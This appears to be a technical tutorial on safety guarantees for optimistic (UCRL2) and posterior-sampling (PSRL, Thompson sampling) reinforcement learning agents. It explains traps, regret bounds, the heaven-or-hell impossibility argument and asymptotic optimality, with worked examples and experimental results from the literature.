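# Safety guarantees for optimistic and posterior-sampling reinforcement learning agents

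## Why exploration can be fatal: traps, regret and two ways to explore

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an AI system, called the agent, can learn to act well by trial and error. The agent does not know in advance how its surroundings will respond to its actions. After each action it receives a number, the reward, which measures how well it is doing, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Some game-playing programs and robots have learned this way.

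An agent that always repeats the best action it knows may miss a better one, so it has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Two methods are standard. An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable hypothesis that is still plausible were true. A posterior-sampling agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and acts on it for a while. Researchers have proved that, with either method, the agent's losses from ignorance stay small in the long run. Most of these theorems assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, which is false for a robot that can drive off a pier. When some mistakes are permanent, a proof needs other assumptions, and it is less clear that what is proved should be called safety.

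### The agent, its environment and its beliefs

In the formal model, the agent chooses an action at each time step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's 2016 doctoral thesis, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data packets it sends. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached its goal. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy gives the probability of each next action for every possible history. An environment gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action. Rewards usually lie between 0 and 1.

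An agent that runs forever can collect an infinite sum of reward, which is hard to compare with another infinite sum. Discounting solves this by giving later rewards less weight. Under geometric discounting, a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a fixed number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one, and the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight. Leike calls such a span the effective horizon. An agent with a short effective horizon has little reason to avoid permanent damage, because most of the damage falls beyond that horizon. Many theorems therefore describe the limit in which γ approaches 1 and the agent plans ever further ahead.

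The simplest environment is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with fixed but unknown rates of payment. Nothing the agent does today changes what the machines pay tomorrow. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states. The agent sees which state it is in, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Most of the old Atari video games fit this description, as Leike notes, once one combines the last four frames of the screen into a single observation. (One frame alone does not show which way a ball is moving.)

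The agent does not know its environment, but it can hold a list of candidates, called the hypothesis class. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate. After each observation, it applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the observation under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The revised probabilities are the posterior. Suppose a slot machine pays out either 80% or 20% of the time, and the agent starts by considering both rates equally likely. After one payout, the posterior is 80% for the higher rate and 20% for the lower. If the payout had been equally likely under both hypotheses, the probabilities would not have changed.

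All of this depends on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. Leike makes this assumption for any countable class and argues that it is weak when the class is very large, such as the class of all computable environments. It is a strong assumption for a class of ten models that an engineer wrote by hand.

### Regret, and the comfort of resets

Researchers usually measure a learning agent's performance by its regret, which is the expected reward it loses compared with a reference policy, normally the best policy for the true environment. If the best slot machine pays 0.8 per pull on average and the agent expects to collect 740 over 1,000 pulls, its regret is 60. An agent that settles permanently on a machine paying 0.7 loses 0.1 on every pull, so its regret grows in proportion to time. This is called linear regret, and it means the agent never learns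 to act well. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than time. For example, if regret equals the square root of the number of steps, it is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000, so the average loss per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A class of environments is usually called learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in every environment in the class.

Bandits are learnable because a bad pull wastes only that pull. Much of the theory of MDPs limits the harm from exploration in a similar way, by dividing time into episodes. The environment returns to a starting state at the end of each episode, so exploration can at worst ruin the rest of one episode. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) suggests that one can often impose episodes even on a system that has none, such as a power plant whose production levels one might sensibly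 plan a day at a time. But an artificial episode is only a planning device and doesn't reset the system, so a turbine damaged in one episode is still damaged when the next begins.

### Traps and the mirror-image argument

A trap is a state from which the agent can no longer recover the long-run reward that was available before it entered. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that "forces a linear lower bound on regret" once reached, so the agent's regret grows at least in proportion to time, however well it behaves afterwards.

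Kosoy, an independent researcher, uses a pair of tiny environments to show that no algorithm can be guaranteed to avoid traps in general. In each environment, an agent has two buttons, left and right. In the left-safe environment, pressing left gives a reward of 1 each time, but once the agent presses right, its reward is 0 from that press on, whatever it does. The right-safe environment is the same with the buttons swapped. The agent knows how both environments work but not which one it is in.

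At the first step the agent has seen nothing, so it presses left with the same probability p in both environments. In the left-safe environment it presses right with probability 1 − p and then loses everything, so its expected regret over T steps is at least (1 − p)T. In the right-safe environment its expected regret is at least pT. These two bounds add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, which means that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two environments.

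Unlimited computing power does not help the agent, and neither does tossing a coin, since randomizing only changes p. The problem arises even in a small, simple class of two environments, both two-state MDPs. Leike credits the example to Hutter's 2005 book, in a version where one action leads to "heaven" (reward 1 forever) and the other to "hell" (reward 0 forever). Osband and Van Roy also use heaven and hell, and observe that if the two cases are equally likely, no algorithm has an expected regret below T/2. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They explain that the agent can neither neglect an untried action, since it might lead to paradise, nor risk taking it, since it might lead to disaster.

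Adding a third button marked "wait" helps only if the agent can learn something while it waits. Suppose that waiting always gives a reward of 0.6 and reveals nothing. In both environments, an agent that waits forever then gets 0.4 less per step than the best policy, so its regret is again linear.

So any guarantee needs something beyond trial and error. Plaut and colleagues classify the literature by what it adds, and by far the most common choice is to assume that errors are recoverable. One form of this assumption is that the agent can be reset. Another is a condition on how the agent can move between states. In an ergodic MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other whatever policy it follows. A communicating MDP requires only that, for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other. Leike defines recoverability for environments that need not be MDPs. Suppose one agent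 follows the worst possible policy up to time t and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future values shrinks to zero as t grows.

Another, less visible way to assume the problem away is to keep the traps but compare the agent at each moment with the best policy from its current position, rather than with a policy that would have avoided the traps. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in hell then counts as a success, because all actions there are equally worthless and any choice is "optimal". Asymptotic optimality, the property that in the limit the agent does as well as possible from its current position, works in the same way. Kosoy criticizes this kind of score more harshly, remarking that algorithms that achieve sublinear regret for general enough classes eventually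 enter every trap they encounter.

The known guarantees mostly cover situations where no mistake is fatal or where many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Kosoy says that neither fits a spacecraft, a surgical operation or a rescue, unless a simulation is good enough for all the training. The remaining option is to give the agent outside knowledge. Some researchers give it a list of forbidden actions or a policy they already know to be safe. Kosoy argues that people have the necessary knowledge for any task they can do, but that much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as mathematics, so it is attractive to let the agent ask a human during learning. Kosoy proved a regret bound for agents that ask for help in finite MDPs with traps, and Plaut and colleagues proved one for infinite state spaces.

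### Optimism, posterior sampling and Bayes-optimality

Osband and Van Roy compare the two ways to explore, which differ little as procedures. The optimistic agent begins each episode by building a confidence set of the hypotheses that remain plausible given the data so far, at a chosen error rate. It then searches over all policies and all hypotheses in the set for the pair with the highest long-run reward, follows that policy for the episode, records what happens, and rebuilds the set. The posterior-sampling agent draws a single hypothesis from its posterior instead of searching over a set. It computes the best policy for that hypothesis, follows it for an episode, updates the posterior and draws again.

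Posterior sampling is much older than optimism. Thompson proposed it for bandits in 1933, and many authors call it Thompson sampling. Strens extended it to MDPs in 2000. When there are no episodes, the designer has to decide how long the agent should follow each draw from the posterior. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent follows each draw for one effective horizon.

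Both methods are sensible as long as mistakes do little harm. An optimistic agent picks an action because it might be excellent. If it is, the agent has lost nothing, and if it isn't, the result is evidence against the hypothesis that predicted it would be. A posterior-sampling agent also tries and learns from such actions, but it picks each one with roughly the probability that it believes the action is best, so it still tries unlikely options, but only rarely.

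Neither method weighs the possible loss from a mistake against the possible gain. The Bayes-optimal agent does, because it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over all its hypotheses and weighted by its belief in each. This average includes the reward the agent can expect from using what it learns along the way. Such an agent does explore, as Leike stresses, but only when the expected gain from exploring outweighs the expected loss.

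A bandit problem from Leike's thesis shows how differently the two approaches can perform even when every mistake is reversible. One arm always gives a reward of 1 − ε. Exactly one of n other arms gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent does not know which is the good one. With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and 100 pulls, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the certain arm every time and has a regret of 1. The posterior sampler, if it draws a new hypothesis after each pull, always acts on one in which one of the other arms is best. It therefore tries them one after another and gets no reward from about 50 pulls before it finds the good arm, which gives only 0.01 more per pull than the certain one.

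The Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring once exploration no longer seems worthwhile, so it may never discover that its prior was wrong. Leike and colleagues cite an earlier result that a sufficiently bad prior can keep a Bayesian agent following an arbitrarily bad policy, provided that the policy yields some reward.

### A worked example: one safe action and one gamble

In Leike's bandit, an agent that wastes a pull loses one reward. In the following example, an agent that chooses wrongly also loses all later rewards. The agent has two actions. Action a gives a reward of 0.6 each round. Action b is irrevocable. Once the agent takes it, every reward from then on is 1 if the good hypothesis is true and 0 if the bad one is. The agent gives the good hypothesis a probability of 0.01.

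The optimistic agent has no data yet, so both hypotheses are in its confidence set. Under the more favourable one, taking b yields 1 for ever, which beats 0.6. The agent therefore takes b in the first round, even though by its own beliefs this ruins it with probability 0.99. Excluding hypotheses with a prior probability below 5% would keep the agent on a. But this cutoff takes no account of the trap, so the agent would still take b if the favourable hypothesis had a prior probability of 0.06.

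The posterior sampler usually avoids b at first, but if it keeps drawing, it will almost surely take b eventually. On each draw, it has a 99% chance of drawing the bad hypothesis, in which case it takes a and receives 0.6. Both hypotheses gave this payment a probability of 1, so by Bayes' rule the agent's belief in the good hypothesis stays at 0.01, and the next draw again has a 1% chance of leading to b. The probability that it has taken b after n draws is therefore 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% after 100 draws and 95% after 300. Drawing less often, say once every 50 rounds, only delays this. Since the draw is random, the agent's choice of b is no evidence that b is good, and b is still fatal with probability 0.99.

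The Bayes-optimal agent values b at 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01 per round and a at 0.6. With geometric discounting, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1, taking a for k rounds and b afterwards is worth 0.6(1 − γ^k) + 0.01γ^k. This value rises with k, so the agent never takes b.

The expected regret of the three agents over 1,000 rounds, with a sampler that draws every round, comes out as follows.

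| Agent | Regret if b is good | Regret if b is fatal | Average, weighted by belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0 | 600 | 594 |
| Posterior sampling | about 40 | about 541 | about 536 |
| Bayes-optimal | 400 | 0 | 4 |

No row has a small number in both middle columns, for the same reason as in the mirror-image argument. The two hypotheses produce identical histories until the agent takes b. An agent with sublinear regret under the good hypothesis must eventually take b with probability approaching 1, so it will do the same under the bad hypothesis. Anyone who judges the three agents only by whether their regret is sublinear when b is good will reject the only agent that avoids the trap.

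The last column shows averages over many runs. In the long run, the posterior sampler earns an average of 0.01 per round, but about 99 runs in 100 settle at 0 and the remaining one settles at 1. An agent that acts in the world only once gets just one of these outcomes. The tutorial *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) treats such rewards as non-ergodic, meaning that the average across many runs can differ from the average over time along one run.

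The Bayes-optimal agent avoids b in this example because b has the lower expected value, not because the agent is cautious. If its belief in the good hypothesis were 0.61 instead of 0.01, b would be worth 0.61 per round, against 0.6 for the alternative. The agent would then take b in the first round, accepting a 39% chance of ruin for an expected gain of 0.01 points per round.

### Three things that people call safety

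Theorems about such agents are called safety results for at least three reasons. The example of a warehouse robot that carries boxes past people is enough to show how the reasons differ.

Sometimes safety means low regret. The robot earns nearly as much reward as the reference policy, and if collisions carry a large penalty, it will have few of them. This guarantee is only as good as the reward and the reference policy. If the policy with the highest reward knocks somebody over once in 10,000 trips, because driving more slowly would lose more reward than the collisions do, a robot with zero regret may do the same.

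Safety can also mean a limit on measured harm. The designer adds a second signal beside the reward, such as the number of collisions, and requires its expected value to stay below a set limit. The designer then doesn't have to weigh speed against injuries in the reward. But the constraint still allows collisions as long as their expected number stays below the limit, and it covers only the harms that the signal counts.

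The most literal safety guarantee is that the agent never causes a given event, or causes it with at most some small probability over its whole life. For example, the robot does not drive off the loading ramp. A robot that stays parked satisfies this guarantee, so it does not imply that the agent is useful. Plaut and colleagues model the two aims separately. In one of their models, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In another, it must earn high reward, which requires avoiding catastrophe but, in any particular MDP, generally takes more than that. Conversely, an event that does not reduce the agent's reward is not a trap in the formal sense, and a theorem about regret does not cover it, however terrible it is for the people nearby.

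## UCRL2 and PSRL: guarantees when every mistake can be undone

The classical theorems about optimism and posterior sampling bound regret, so the only safety they can provide is low regret. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, the standard optimistic algorithm. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analyses its counterpart, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). Both algorithms work in MDPs with finitely many states and actions, and both theorems assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. A UCRL2 agent must be able to travel back from wherever it ends up, and a PSRL agent relies on a reset.

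### How UCRL2 explores

At the start, a UCRL2 agent knows only which states and actions exist. For each action in each state, it has to learn the average reward and the probability of each next state. Rewards are not discounted, so regret is measured against the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can achieve.

UCRL2 divides time into episodes, but here an episode is only the period between two rounds of planning, and the environment does not reset when it ends. In each episode the agent does the following.

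1. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state, and computes the average reward and the frequency of each next state.
2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate. The confidence set consists of all MDPs that stay within every margin.
3. It searches the set for the MDP that allows the highest average reward, and computes the best policy for that MDP.
4. It follows this policy until, for some state and action, the visits in this episode equal all earlier visits together. The count has then doubled, and the agent plans again.

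The margin for an average reward is √(7 log(2SAt/δ) / 2N), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, N is the number of visits to a given state and action, t is the time step and δ is the error rate the designer chooses. The margin for the transition probabilities is √(14 S log(2At/δ) / N), and it limits the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and candidate probabilities. Both margins shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving one takes four times as many visits.

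These margins are wide. With six states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the margin at time step 10,000 is above 2 for any action the agent has taken fewer than 286 times in a given state. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in this measure, so with fewer tries the data don't rule out any transition probabilities for that action in that state.

The search in step 3 covers infinitely many MDPs, but Jaksch and colleagues found a quick way to do it, called extended value iteration. Ordinary value iteration computes how much reward the agent can collect from each state in one step, then in two, and so on. The extended version also adjusts the environment in the agent's favor at every step. It sets each reward as high as the margin permits and moves as much probability as the margin permits from the worst next states to the best one.

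An action that the agent has never tried therefore looks superb, since the margins allow it a reward of 1 and a certain passage to the best state. The confidence set thus serves as a tool of exploration, and the agent is drawn to whatever it knows least about. (Some later algorithms use similar margins for caution, by assuming the worst about costs.)

### Why the loss grows slowly

Jaksch and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most 34·D·S·√(AT log(T/δ)) from any starting state. The diameter D of the MDP is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. D is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating.

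The proof first shows that the true MDP is very probably in the confidence set. The few cases where it is not add at most about √T to the regret.

When the true MDP is in the set, the most favourable MDP in the set is at least as good, so the average reward the agent expects is at least the benchmark, apart from a small planning error. The regret in an episode is then no larger than the gap between the reward the agent expected and the reward it received. This is useful because the agent can correct its expectations with data even though the benchmark is unknown.

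The gap comes only from errors within the margins. An error in a reward adds about as much to the gap as the margin on that reward. An error in the transition probabilities adds at most the margin times the difference in value between the states where the agent might land. That difference never exceeds D, because the agent could always travel from the worse state to the better one in D steps on average, missing at most 1 unit of reward per step.

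The last step is to add up the margins. The margin on the nth visit to a state-action pair is proportional to 1/√n, and the sum of 1/√n over N visits is about 2√N. With T steps spread over SA state-action pairs, the total is at most proportional to √(SAT). Multiplying by D, and by the √S in the transition margin, gives D·S·√(AT).

No algorithm can do much better. Jaksch and colleagues constructed MDPs in which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015·√(DSAT). But the upper bound is informative only for very long runs because its constant is so large. With ten states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds T, the maximum possible regret, for about the first 530 million steps.

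### One trap makes the diameter infinite

The proof works only if the agent can return from the worse state. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge that exploration may take the learner into a "bad part" of the MDP, from which it may need up to D steps to return, and that a finite diameter "seems necessary for interesting bounds".

In the two-action example, no policy leads back once the agent has taken action b. The travel time back is infinite, so D is infinite, and so is the upper bound on regret for every T. A single state with no way back is enough to make D infinite, even in an environment with a million states. UCRL2 still runs in this environment, and like any optimistic agent it will take b early on.

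The diameter D measures whether the agent can go back, not whether it has come to harm. If the good hypothesis is true, the agent can't return from the state that gives reward 1 forever, so D is infinite there too, even though the agent has no reason to return. A bad state that takes 10,000 steps to escape leaves D finite, so the theorem applies. But the number of steps needed to guarantee a given average loss grows roughly with D², so if escape takes ten times as long, the agent may need a hundred times as many steps.

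Setting the error rate δ to 0.001 gives a 99.9% chance that the regret bound holds, but it does not limit the chance that the agent enters any particular state. A smaller δ also widens the margins, so the agent stays optimistic about unfamiliar actions for longer and explores more.

### PSRL and the posterior sampling lemma

Osband and colleagues study an environment that runs in episodes of known length τ. Each episode begins in a state drawn from the same distribution, regardless of how the previous episode ended. The agent draws one MDP from its posterior for each episode. It doesn't need to construct or search a confidence set, so planning takes no more computation than solving one known MDP.

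The proof for UCRL2 doesn't carry over directly because an optimistic estimate is always at least as high as the truth, while a random draw may be too low. Osband and colleagues replace optimism with the posterior sampling lemma, which assumes that the true MDP is drawn at random from the prior. Given everything the agent has observed before an episode, the true MDP and the sampled MDP have the same distribution, so any quantity computed from an MDP and the agent's past observations has the same expected value for both.

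The slot machine from the previous section shows why. After one payout, the machine has the higher rate with probability 80%, and the agent draws that rate with the same probability, though any given draw may still be wrong.

The regret in an episode is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the agent follows, both measured in the true MDP. The agent can't compute the best policy's value, but by the lemma, its expectation equals the expected value of the sampled MDP's best policy, measured in the sampled MDP. The agent follows the sampled MDP's best policy, so the expected regret equals the expected difference between that policy's value in the sampled MDP and its value in the true MDP.

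From here the proof resembles the one for UCRL2. It uses confidence sets to show that the sampled MDP and the true one move closer together as data accumulate, although the agent never uses these sets. This gives an expected regret of order τ·S·√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. The episode length τ replaces the diameter because a bad state can lower the agent's reward only until the episode ends.

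### A rare fatal environment hardly counts

PSRL's bound limits Bayesian regret, the expected regret averaged over the prior. Osband and colleagues point out that other authors more often bound the regret in the worst MDP of a class. UCRL2 has a bound of that kind, which holds for each communicating MDP.

The difference matters when the dangerous environment is improbable. Suppose the environment in the two-action example resets every 1,000 rounds, and the agent gives the bad hypothesis a probability of only 0.001. It will almost certainly take b in the first episode. If the bad hypothesis is true, the agent loses the 600 rewards it would have earned from a, learns that b is bad, and takes a in every later episode. Averaged over the prior, this loss adds 0.001 × 600 = 0.6 to the regret. Another 0.4 or so comes from the small chance that b is good and the agent at first draws the bad hypothesis.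 The Bayesian regret is therefore only about 1 reward in total, however many episodes follow, even though the agent almost always loses 600 rewards when the environment is bad.

A bound on Bayesian regret, which is an average over the prior, also limits the average regret within particular groups of MDPs, but less tightly. Suppose the Bayesian regret is 1,000 and a group of MDPs has a prior probability of 1%. The average regret within this group can then be as high as 100,000, since 1% of 100,000 is 1,000. Osband and colleagues use this reasoning to show that, for any group with a positive prior probability, the regret still grows little faster than √T in the long run. The rarer the group, the longer this can take and the weaker the guarantee at any given time. Under a continuous prior, every single MDP has probability zero, so the argument gives no guarantee for any individual MDP.

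The theorem holds for any prior, as long as the true MDP is drawn from that prior. This is a stronger assumption than realizability. If an engineer gives a fatal environment a probability of one in a million when the correct probability is one in a hundred, the theorem still bounds the average regret under the engineer's prior, but that bound may not hold for the average under the true distribution.

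### How episodes hide fatal errors

In the modified example, the agent took b, incurred the maximum possible loss, and was back at the start 1,000 rounds later. The reset lets the agent recover from mistakes, as the finite diameter does for UCRL2, but it works regardless of the agent's actions. An episodic MDP may contain any number of states with no exit within an episode, but none of them is a trap over the whole run because the environment resets the agent after each episode.

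A regret bound of order √T therefore permits fatal episodes, as long as they become rarer. If an agent drives off a cliff in √K of its first K episodes, its average loss per episode tends to zero while the number of wrecks grows without limit. Wrecks do no harm in a simulator, but a company with one robot needs a bound on the probability of the first one.

Algorithms designed for safety often still rely on resets. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023) add a cost limit to PSRL in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, but their agent also starts every episode in the same state.

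Osband and colleagues ran PSRL without resets, a case their theorem doesn't cover, using UCRL2's doubling rule to decide when to draw a new MDP from the posterior. They tested both algorithms on random MDPs with ten states and five actions, and on RiverSwim, a chain of six states. In RiverSwim, swimming left, with the current, always succeeds and leads to a small reward. Swimming right often fails, but the reward at the far end is much larger. The table gives the total regret over 10,000 steps, averaged over 20 runs.

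| Environment | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, reset every 20 steps | 69 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random MDPs, reset every 20 steps | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |

PSRL did far better than its theorem guarantees. For RiverSwim with resets, the explicit regret bound in the paper's appendix is roughly 300,000, which is 30 times the number of steps. But even the runs without resets contained no traps. In RiverSwim the agent can always turn round, and in the random MDPs every action has some chance of leading to every state. The experiments show that PSRL learns quickly where mistakes are reversible, but they didn't test it where mistakes are permanent.

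### Does sampling beat optimism?

PSRL did much better than UCRL2 even though the two algorithms have similar bounds. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, attribute this to the way UCRL2 builds its confidence set, with a separate margin for every state and action. Each margin may be reasonable on its own, but the most favourable MDP in the set is favourable everywhere at once, which is far less plausible than being favourable at any one state and action.

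Osband and Van Roy illustrate this with an agent that has no decisions to make. In each episode it moves from a starting state to one of 2N other states, all equally likely, and receives a reward of 0 or 1 depending on the state. The average reward is 1/2, which the agent could soon learn by averaging past rewards. UCRL2 instead assumes that its estimates for all 2N states are too low at once. If 100 independent estimates are each off by about 1 unit, the errors mostly cancel and the sum is off by about 10 units, but the sum of 100 upper limits is off by 100. In general, the optimistic estimate is too wide by a factor of about √S. Osband and Van Roy generated 1,000 episodes of data and found that UCRL2's estimates became far too high as N grew, even when they gave it the exact transition probabilities. PSRL's estimates remained stable. Optimism at every time step of a long episode adds up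 in a similar way.

They also proved that PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice the regret bound of any optimistic algorithm, existing or future, whose bound is proved in the standard way. For a common family of priors, they improved PSRL's bound from order H·S·√(AT) to H·√(SAT), where H is the episode length, and they conjectured that the true rate is √(HSAT).

Osband and Van Roy tested these rates on a chain of N states with episodes of N steps. The agent earns a positive expected reward only if it moves right at every step, and an agent that explores without a plan needs about 2^N episodes to discover this. They ran chains of up to 100 states for up to ten million episodes, with ten random seeds each. As the rates predicted, learning time grew almost exactly as N⁵ for UCRL2, N⁴ for a variant of PSRL with cruder random draws, and N³ for PSRL. Doubling the length of the chain thus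 multiplied the learning time by about 32 for UCRL2 and about 8 for PSRL.

This is good evidence against UCRL2's particular margins, but weaker evidence against optimism itself. In *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020) gave the algorithm margins that shrink faster when outcomes vary little. This reduced its regret to order √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. Since Γ is often much smaller than S, this can remove most of the surplus factor. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a sampling algorithm whose worst-case guarantees equal those of optimistic algorithms in a wide range of settings, and concludes that the two methods use data equally efficiently.

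Osband and Van Roy expected that an optimistic algorithm that learned as efficiently as PSRL would take too long to compute. That now looks too pessimistic for finite MDPs without resets. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) presents an optimistic algorithm that runs in reasonable time and achieves the best possible rate of worst-case regret. This doesn't settle which method is better on a typical problem, and PSRL remains simpler to run. Which method is better makes little difference to safety. In all these experiments a wrong move wasted at most time or the rest of an episode, and where traps exist, an agent that explores more efficiently may reach them sooner.

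### Bounds for environments that are not communicating

Many ordinary environments have an infinite diameter only because their state space includes states the agent can never reach. In the taxi problem, a standard test, a state consists of the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. This gives 500 combinations, of which 100 can never occur in a normal run. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) showed that UCRL2 has linear regret here, because it assumes the maximum reward in states it has never seen and keeps trying to reach them.

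Such environments are usually weakly communicating, which means that their states form two groups. Within the first, the agent can get from any state to any other. The second contains only states that the agent, whatever policy it follows, either never visits or eventually leaves for good. The optimal long-run average reward is then the same from every state. A weakly communicating MDP therefore has no traps, in the sense of actions that permanently lower the best average reward still available.

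Bartlett and Tewari's *REGAL* (2012) extended the UCRL2 bound to this class by replacing the diameter with the span, which is the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make under an optimal policy. The span is never larger than the diameter and stays finite when some states are unreachable, but the designer must supply an upper limit on it. A second version of the algorithm was meant to remove this requirement, but Fruit and colleagues found a serious flaw in its proof. They also found a related gap in two regret bounds for posterior sampling without resets. These bounds require a single upper limit on the span that holds for every MDP the prior can generate, and they argue that such a limit very probably doesn't exist for most continuous priors.

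The TUCRL algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the span. Once the agent has tried an action often enough without reaching a new state, it provisionally assumes that the action never leads to one. It periodically reconsiders this assumption, in case such a transition is possible but rare. The resulting regret is of order √T and depends on the diameter of only the reachable part of the state space.

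The abstract describes TUCRL as the first algorithm to explore efficiently "in any finite Markov Decision Process", but the agent must start in a part of the MDP where, from every state it can reach, some policy leads back to the start. The MDP may contain states that the agent could never leave, provided that it can't reach them.

Unreachable states can make learning harder even when they are harmless. Fruit and colleagues consider an agent that can earn 1/2 per step, or try an action that leads with an unknown probability ε to a place where it can earn 1 per step. An efficient learner has to keep trying the action if ε is tiny but positive, but every attempt is wasted if ε is zero. They prove that no algorithm can learn in reasonable time for every positive ε and also keep its regret logarithmic in T when ε is zero. In a communicating MDP, however, UCRL2 eventually achieves logarithmic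 regret.

Later research has mostly tightened the bounds while still assuming that mistakes can be undone. Boone and Zhang reach the best possible rate for weakly communicating MDPs without knowing the span, but their guarantee attains that rate only after a number of steps proportional to S⁴⁰A²⁰ and to the tenth power of the span. For six states, two actions and a span of 1, that is more than 10³⁷ steps. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) greatly reduces this initial overhead, to terms that grow with S³A and the square of the span. Its bound is also tighter on easier problems, with nearly constant regret in a deterministic MDP. It still requires a weakly communicating MDP, as do all the results in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025).

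*Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) gives a regret bound of order √T for a different kind of algorithm that improves a policy directly and needs no resets. It assumes a unichain MDP, in which every fixed policy eventually settles into a single group of states, wherever it starts. This again excludes avoidable traps. In the two-action example, the policy that always chooses *a* stays forever in either the start state or the fatal state, depending on where it begins, which violates the assumption.

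Zamir and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no such assumption, by measuring regret differently. Their γ-regret compares the agent's reward at each step with the best discounted value from its current state, scaled to a reward per step. In the two-action example, an agent that takes the fatal action has a γ-regret of 0.6 in that round and 0 in every later round, while its ordinary regret over 1,000 rounds is 600. Zamir and colleagues acknowledge that γ-regret may appear weaker, and it plainly is for an agent in a trap. Jaksch and colleagues had already objected to measures of this type in 2010, because an agent can score perfectly without ever reaching the states with good rewards.

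None of these bounds limits ordinary regret in an environment where the agent can fall into a trap. The mirror-image argument rules out such a bound for any class that contains both the left-safe and the right-safe environment. Plaut and colleagues prove a theorem for multichain MDPs, where the agent may enter a region it can't leave, but their agent can ask a mentor before it acts.

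## Optimistic agents and Thompson sampling in general environments

UCRL2 and PSRL learn by revisiting states and recording what happens there. A general environment never resets, and the next observation and reward may depend on the whole history, so the agent may never be in the same situation twice. For example, a door may unlock at step 5,000, or a machine may fail because the agent pressed a button a year earlier.

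An agent can still learn to act well in such environments, in a limited sense. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proves this for optimistic agents with finite and some infinite hypothesis classes. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) adds countable classes and better error bounds. Leike and colleagues prove a similar theorem for posterior sampling (Thompson sampling). These theorems hold even if the environment contains traps, but only because they define good performance relative to the position the agent has reached, however it got there.

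### What asymptotic optimality means

The value of a policy after a history h is its expected discounted reward from then on, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1. Let V*(h) be the best achievable value in the true environment, and V^π(h) the value of the agent's policy π. The agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap V*(h) − V^π(h) goes to zero as the history grows, whichever environment in the class is the true one. Both values start from the history that the agent's own actions have produced.

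Since histories are random, "goes to zero" can mean several things.

- **Strong** asymptotic optimality: with probability 1, the gap itself goes to zero.
- Asymptotic optimality **in mean**: the expected gap goes to zero. Because the gap lies between 0 and 1, this is the same as saying that the probability of a gap larger than ε goes to zero, for every ε above 0.
- **Weak** asymptotic optimality: with probability 1, the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero.

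The strong form implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Leike and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between two slot machines, one paying 0 and the other 1, and pulls the worse one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its average gap goes to zero, so it is weakly optimal. But the gap is at least 1 − γ at each of those steps, so the agent is not optimal in mean. Both weaker forms allow infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the mistakes become rare or improbable.

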